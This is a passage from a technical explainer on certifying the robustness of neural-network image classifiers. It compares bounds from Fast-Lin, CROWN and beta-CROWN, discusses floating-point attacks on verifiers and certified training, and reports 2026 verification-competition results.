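On networks with one hidden layer, Fast-Lip certifies ℓ1 radii 24% to 31% larger than Fast-Lin's and also larger than CROWN's. For random target classes, its ℓ2 radius is only 7% smaller than Fast-Lin's. Its ℓ1 computation takes 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.14 seconds for Fast-Lin.

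Its radius then shrinks rapidly with each layer. As a percentage of Fast-Lin's radius, for random rival classes, it develops as follows:

| Norm | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 131% | 87% | 46% | 27% | 11% | 11% |
| ℓ2 | 93% | 61% | 34% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| ℓ∞ | 81% | 56% | 32% | 18% | 8% | 6% |

The decline comes from Fast-Lip's interval bounds on the derivatives, which loosen with depth.

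In the ℓ2 norm, the product of layer norms certified larger radii than Fast-Lip on both the MNIST network with three hidden layers and the network with 10,240 neurons. On the latter, its average radius for random rival classes was 0.0108, about three times Fast-Lip's 0.0033. On the MNIST network, it also certified a larger radius than Fast-Lin against the least likely class (0.237 versus 0.207), though CROWN reached 0.251.

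### The radii in brightness levels

An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. In these units, the average ℓ∞ radii and attack distortions for random rival classes are:

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack | Attack ÷ CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 1,024 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 33 | 3.9 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 38 | 5.8 |
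| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 33 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 × 2,048 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 6.0 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 4.8 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 1,024 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 5.6 | 13 |

On MNIST, the certificates cover changes of a few levels in every pixel, which a person would hardly see. On CIFAR-10, the average radius is less than one level. Any change to an ordinary image file moves at least one value by a full level, so an ℓ∞ certificate of this size covers no other image that the file format can represent. It can still rule out errors from tiny changes to unrounded inputs.

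The ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates for the same networks do cover other image files. On the network with 10,240 neurons, CROWN's average ℓ2 radius of 0.052 allows a change of one level in about 178 of the image's 3,072 values, or of 13 levels in a single value. The average ℓ1 radius of 0.91 allows changes totaling 232 levels, divided among the values in any way.

The exact radii of these networks are unknown, so the last column of the table combines two possible errors, since the certificate may be too low and the attack's distortion too high. On MNIST, the attack's distortion hardly changes with depth, while CROWN's radius falls by 70% between one and three hidden layers. CLEVER's estimates are also nearly flat, at 18, 18 and 20 levels. Most likely, the bounds become looser with depth and the networks do not become much more fragile. Results on the small networks support this explanation, because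 the attack was close to the exact answer there and the certificates were not. This remains an inference, because an attack that is strong on a network with 20 neurons per layer may be weaker on one with 1,024.

On the network with 10,240 neurons, CROWN raised the certified radius by about a quarter, from 0.23 to 0.29 levels. The attack needed 4.8 levels, so this gain closed only about 1% of the gap between the certificate and the attack.

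Testing against random rival classes also makes the networks look more robust than they are, since a real attacker may accept any wrong answer. Weng and colleagues computed the radius against all rivals at once for two of the large networks. On the MNIST network with two hidden layers, this reduced Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radius from 0.0222 to 0.0181 and the attack's distortion from 0.148 to 0.099. The radius against the runner-up alone was 0.0183, so the runner-up nearly always determines the radius against all rivals.

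### Networks trained to resist attacks

All the results so far concern ordinarily trained networks. Weng and colleagues also certified MNIST networks with two kinds of defence. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened class probabilities of another network. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples as training data, in this case with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. These are Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radii for random rival classes:

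| Hidden layers | No defence | Distillation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.112 |

Adversarial training raised the certified radius eightfold on one network and nearly fourteenfold on the other. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 98.5% to 97.3% with two hidden layers and from 98.6% to 98.1% with three. Across the three rival classes, the resulting radii are between a third and two-thirds of the 0.3 used in training, although Weng and colleagues call them close to 0.3.

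A defended network may have a larger certificate only because it is easier to bound. But if its certified average exceeds the average distortion at which the attack changed the undefended network's answer, the defence has made the network more robust on these averages, apart from any small difference in which misclassified images were left out. With two hidden layers, the attack average was 0.148, and the adversarially trained network's certified average, a lower bound on its exact average, is 0.173, so adversarial training improved robustness in this sense. The certified average for distillation is only 0.038, so this comparison doesn't show whether distillation helped. With three hidden layers, the certified average for adversarial training exceeds the attack average when the target is the runner-up class (0.096 against 0.086) but not when it is a random class (0.112 against 0.130).

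### How far to trust the speed comparisons

The running times of Reluplex and Fast-Lin, which differ by factors of millions, are for different tasks. Reluplex finds the exact radius, while Fast-Lin finds one two to three times too small. To find the exact radius, an exact solver must also check large balls with many unstable neurons. In the tests on aircraft networks described earlier, Reluplex needed seconds for a small ball and hours for one ten times as large. Reluplex would probably check a ball of the size that Fast-Lin certifies in far less time than the table lists for finding exact radii.

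Running times also depend on the implementation. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex as a proof of concept on GLPK, a free linear-programming solver. Tjeng and colleagues later ran their own verifier with three different solvers on an MNIST network trained for robustness. The verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, 19 with the free solver Cbc and 36 with GLPK. With GLPK, it also timed out on almost 4% of the images.

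Verification time depends heavily on how the problem is stated, as well as on the solver's speed. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight simple problems about the aircraft networks. It solved three in a second each but did not solve the other five within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the neurons' ranges over all possible images instead of over the perturbation ball, their average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

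Using a good formulation and Gurobi, Tjeng and colleagues solved the 20-neuron networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though on eight processors instead of one. A speedup of that size would cut Reluplex's 11.6 hours to about 40 seconds to 7 minutes. Fast-Lin, at 6 milliseconds, is still thousands of times faster than that, but its speedup of several million over Reluplex mostly reflects the state of exact solvers in 2017.

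An exact solver's average time is also a poor guide to its time on a typical image. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues needed no branching for at least half of the images, but it averaged 750 branches and reached a maximum of 50,360. A few hard images can dominate such an average, which may be why Reluplex averaged 134 seconds against the runner-up class, 38 against a random class and 360 against the least likely class. Neither of the 2018 papers reports medians or the spread between images. Fast-Lin does no such search, and its times vary much less.

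The comparison with LP is fairer. Both methods ran on one thread of the same processor, and the LP solver, Gurobi, is highly optimized, whereas Fast-Lin was written in Python. On the network with one hidden layer, LP's average time in the ℓ2 norm ranged from 156 to 419 seconds depending on the rival class, and Fast-Lin's speedup from 956 to 3,305 times. Fast-Lin's advantage grows when the certificate must cover all nine rival classes, because LP must solve a separate program for each. On the network with two hidden layers, this raised LP's ℓ∞ time from 53 to 227 seconds, while Fast-Lin still took about one second.

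## What the certificates prove and where they fall short

When CROWN certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 for a photograph, it proves that the network, evaluated in exact arithmetic, gives the same class to every input whose values each differ from the photograph's by less than 0.01. The proof covers only that photograph, norm and radius, and any retraining of the network requires a new certificate.

### What lies outside the guarantee

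A certificate proves that the predicted class stays the same for every change within the certified radius, but the class itself may be wrong. A network that mistakes a dog for a cat can have a large certified radius around that image. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change of size up to a fixed ε alters the class. Certified accuracy on test images proves nothing about a new image, but a user can compute a certificate for that image without knowing its correct label.

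A certificate in one norm gives some protection in the others. No coordinate can change by more than the ℓ1 or ℓ2 size of the whole change, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 is also a valid ℓ1 and ℓ2 radius. Converting in the other direction gives a much weaker guarantee. Changing n coordinates by ε each produces an ℓ2 distance of ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius must be divided by √n to give an ℓ∞ radius. On the CIFAR-10 network with 10,240 neurons, CROWN's average ℓ2 radius of 0.052 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0009, slightly less than the 0.0011 that CROWN certified directly.

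Some changes that look small to a person are large in all three norms. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along every sharp edge by almost the full brightness range, which puts the shifted picture far outside any ball in the 2018 experiments.

### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation when they evaluate a network, keeping about seven significant digits in single precision, a common format for neural networks. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A verifier can therefore compute a positive bound when the exact bound is negative, and a running network can compute a negative margin when the exact margin is positive.

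Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that expose such errors. They attacked the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues in three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just declares the network robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find a point in the ball where the margin is almost zero.
3. Change the pixels of that point at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, until the running network misclassifies it.

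The test covered 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network operations. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

CROWN's bounds were too loose for this attack to work. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its lower bound falls below zero well before the true margin does. An attacker who also chooses the weights can still get a false certificate from CROWN. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷ and the other class's score is a neuron whose exact maximum over the ball is zero. CROWN proved that this neuron stays off. In all five implementations, rounding errors pushed its value above 10⁻⁷ for some input in the ball, which changed the class. This matters to anyone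 who relies on a certificate when accepting a network from an untrusted supplier.

Outward rounding prevents the verifier's rounding errors from producing a false certificate. Suppose a computer keeps three decimals, and the exact lower bound on a margin is 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, which certifies nothing. Rounding each fraction to the nearest thousandth gives 0.667 − 0.333 − 0.333 = 0.001, so the verifier wrongly reports success. With outward rounding, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. It computes 0.666 − 0.334 − 0.334 = −0.002, which is looser than the exact bound but never above it. DeepZ and DeepPoly already include such safeguards.

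This restores the guarantee for the network in exact arithmetic. To cover the network as it runs in practice, the verifier's intervals must also contain every possible rounding error in that run, and these errors depend on the software and the processor. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest specifying which implementations a sound verifier's results cover. They warn against verifying a slightly larger ε as a safety margin, since a network can amplify its rounding errors by any factor.

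### Why the bounds loosen with size and depth

Even in exact arithmetic, certified radii usually fall short of the exact ones, and the shortfall can grow with the number of unstable neurons. The ℓ1 example from the previous section shows this when it has n inputs instead of two:

g = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(xₙ),

with all inputs at zero and an ℓ1 ball of radius ε. The exact radius is still 1, but the neurons' upper lines, (xᵢ + ε)/2, now allow their outputs to add up to (n + 1)ε/2. This limits the certified radius to 2/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two neurons and 0.02 for 100. Fast-Lin, CROWN and the triangle linear program all give this result, because they share the upper line and treat each neuron's range separately.

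Depth adds to the problem because each layer's lines depend on ranges that already include the errors of earlier layers. In the deeper example from the Fast-Lin section, the true range of the neuron p = y₁ − y₂ at ε = 1 is −2 to 2, but Fast-Lin's first-layer lines give −2.25 to 2.25. The band around p's ReLU then has a height of 1.125 instead of 1. If each layer widened the ranges by a further 12.5%, after ten layers they would be more than three times their true width.

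### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

Better lines can reduce these errors only up to a point, because none can give tighter bounds than LP-Full, which uses the triangle relaxation for the margin and for all the hidden neurons' ranges. Weng and colleagues could run LP-Full only on very small networks, but Salman and colleagues ran it on much larger ones to measure how much improvement was still possible. They solved about 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

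They compared the resulting radii with those of Kolter and Wong's fast method, which gives the same bound as Fast-Lin, and with the distances at which a strong gradient attack succeeded. These are average ℓ∞ values over ten MNIST images, for networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Training | Fast method | Best relaxation | Attack | Attack ÷ best relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
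| 2 | ordinary | 0.0142 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 | 1.8 |
| 9 | ordinary | 0.0114 | 0.0142 | 0.0314 | 2.2 |
| 2 | on adversarial examples | 0.0417 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 | 1.9 |
| 9 | on adversarial examples | 0.0194 | 0.0254 | 0.0946 | 3.7 |
| 2 | on a certified bound | 0.0815 | 0.0853 | 0.1181 | 1.4 |
| 9 | on a certified bound | 0.0683 | 0.0740 | 0.1039 | 1.4 |

For all the MNIST networks without certified training, the attack distance was roughly 1.5 to 5 times the best certified radius. Part of this gap could come from the attack, since attacks overestimate the minimum distortion.

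A separate experiment on the MNIST test set shows that the relaxation causes much of the gap. For an ordinarily trained network and ε = 0.02, the attack found errors on 10.1% of the images, while the best relaxation failed to certify 26.4%. The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, with up to an hour per image, proved that at most 13.5% were vulnerable. Therefore, at least 12.9% of the images were robust even though no single-neuron relaxation could certify them. The fast method failed to certify 35.1%, so the best relaxation closed about a third of its gap to the attack, but required vastly more computation.

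Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to methods that relax each neuron's activation function using only that neuron's range. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, and one of its fast algorithms outperformed the strongest method limited by the barrier. Two other responses have been more influential. One is to train networks so that loose bounds suffice, and the other is to split unstable neurons into cases.

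### Training networks to be certifiable

The last two rows of the table show the effect of certified training. Training on a certified bound pushes the network towards weights that make the bound tight, partly by leaving fewer neurons unstable.

Training a network for certified robustness requires a new bound each time an image is used, which makes CROWN slow. CROWN-IBP, which a team led by CROWN's first author introduced in 2019, reduces the computation by using interval arithmetic for the hidden neurons and CROWN's backward pass only for the margins. During training, it can gradually shift from this bound to a pure interval bound.

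Certified training costs ordinary accuracy. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons misclassified 2.05% of unaltered test images after ordinary training. Certified training for ε = 0.1 raised this to 4.09%, and for ε = 0.3 to 39%. Larger networks and better methods have reduced the cost, but it remains high on harder images. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for six recent convolutional networks, where TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes:

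| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

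Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so protecting against changes of even two brightness levels lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points or more. But the certified radii are far larger than in 2018, when CROWN's average on CIFAR-10 was about half a level or less.

The last column lists images that the verifier could not decide within 1,000 seconds. For the wide network at 2/255, the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is between 60.3% and 74.6%, and for the standard network it is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Because of the undecided images, these ranges overlap, and we can't tell which network is more robust.

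### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Tighter bounds often make worse training objectives. Jovanović and colleagues report in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) that training with interval arithmetic often gives higher certified robustness than training with CROWN or DeepZ, even though CROWN and DeepZ usually give tighter bounds on an ordinarily trained network. This is surprising because a tighter bound penalizes the network less for the verifier's errors.

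Their explanation is that gradient descent works best when the training objective varies smoothly with the weights, and tighter relaxations tend to make it jump or bend sharply. CROWN's slope rule is an example. For a neuron with l = −1, the lower slope switches from 0 to 1 when u reaches 1. If the neuron's output is the quantity to bound, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can therefore drop its lower bound from 0 to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0.

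*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses this by smoothing the objective. It also points out that the leading methods instead deliberately train on unsound interval bounds. MTL-IBP, which produced the six networks above, combines an interval bound with the loss on adversarial examples. The certificates remain valid because a separate, sound verifier computes them after training.

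### Splitting unstable neurons

Branch and bound closes the gap for a network whose weights are already fixed. It splits an unstable neuron into an on case and an off case, so that the neuron is exactly linear in each, and computes a lower bound on the margin for both. If a case's bound is still negative, the method splits another neuron within that case. The network is certified once every remaining case has a positive bound.

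In the two-neuron example at ε = 1, the margin is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.25. CROWN's lower bound was −0.25 and the best slopes raised it to 0, so neither could certify this radius. Splitting the second neuron is enough:

- If it is on, the margin is at least z₁ − z₂ + 2.25 = 2x₂ + 2.25, which is at least 0.25.
- If it is off, the margin is at least z₁ + 2.25, which is at least 1.25.

The lower of the two bounds, 0.25, is the exact minimum. The same split certifies every ε below the exact radius of 1.125.

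Splitting the first neuron instead is less effective. In the off case, the first ReLU outputs zero and the second keeps its upper line, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 0.75z₂. The minimum of this bound over the whole ball is −0.75, at the point (2, −1). But z₁ is 1 there, so the point is outside the off case, which requires z₁ ≤ 0. CROWN's formula ignores that condition, a problem that *Beta-CROWN* solves. A linear-programming solver can also enforce the condition but takes much longer.

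β-CROWN includes the condition by adding a term βz₁ with β ≥ 0. Since z₁ is never positive in the off case, this term can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid bound:

1.5 − 0.75z₂ + βz₁ = 1.5 + (β − 0.75)x₁ + (β + 0.75)x₂.

With β = 0.75, x₁ cancels and the minimum rises from −0.75 to 0. For the on case, the method subtracts βz₁ instead. Any β ≥ 0 is sound, so gradient methods can tune β together with the slopes α. The on case also gives 0, so splitting the first neuron gains nothing over tuning the slopes alone. The benefit of splitting therefore depends on which neuron is split as well as on the bound used.

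The number of cases can still double with every split, up to the 2ᵏ patterns of an exhaustive search. β-CROWN makes large searches practical because graphics processors can bound many cases at once using little more than matrix multiplication. It was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still a sound bound on the margin.

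### The 2026 verification competition

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned slopes with this search, won VNN-COMP again in 2026. The competition has grown since 2025, when eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and a regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit.

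α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also solved all 245 instances of the extended track. Vibecheck, a new tool whose developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months, came second with 3,108 instances in the regular track. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
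|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles (3-SAT) written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
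| Networks with certified training | – | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the same aircraft networks. Some of their checks took days or never finished, while the 2026 time limit was 116 seconds. The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict difficulty. The small vision transformers left the most instances unsolved, while α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The benchmark of networks with certified training was deliberately made hard by including images that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds.

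SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the same competition, roughly shows how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes, and never splits a neuron. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which explains part of the difference on large networks. On the small aircraft networks, where hardware should matter less, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

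The results also show why soundness needs testing. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, but the organizers usually learn that a reported proof is wrong only if another tool produces a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark leaves out images for which a strong attack had found adversarial examples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed. SoundnessBench, another benchmark, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received one.

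Rounding is still a problem for the judges too. In 2026 they required a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, but gave full points if the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001. A near miss like this does not count against a tool that claims a proof. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and two other tools received credit for 17 counterexamples each, so at least one instance counted as both proved and refuted. A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to require every tool to produce a proof of its positive results.
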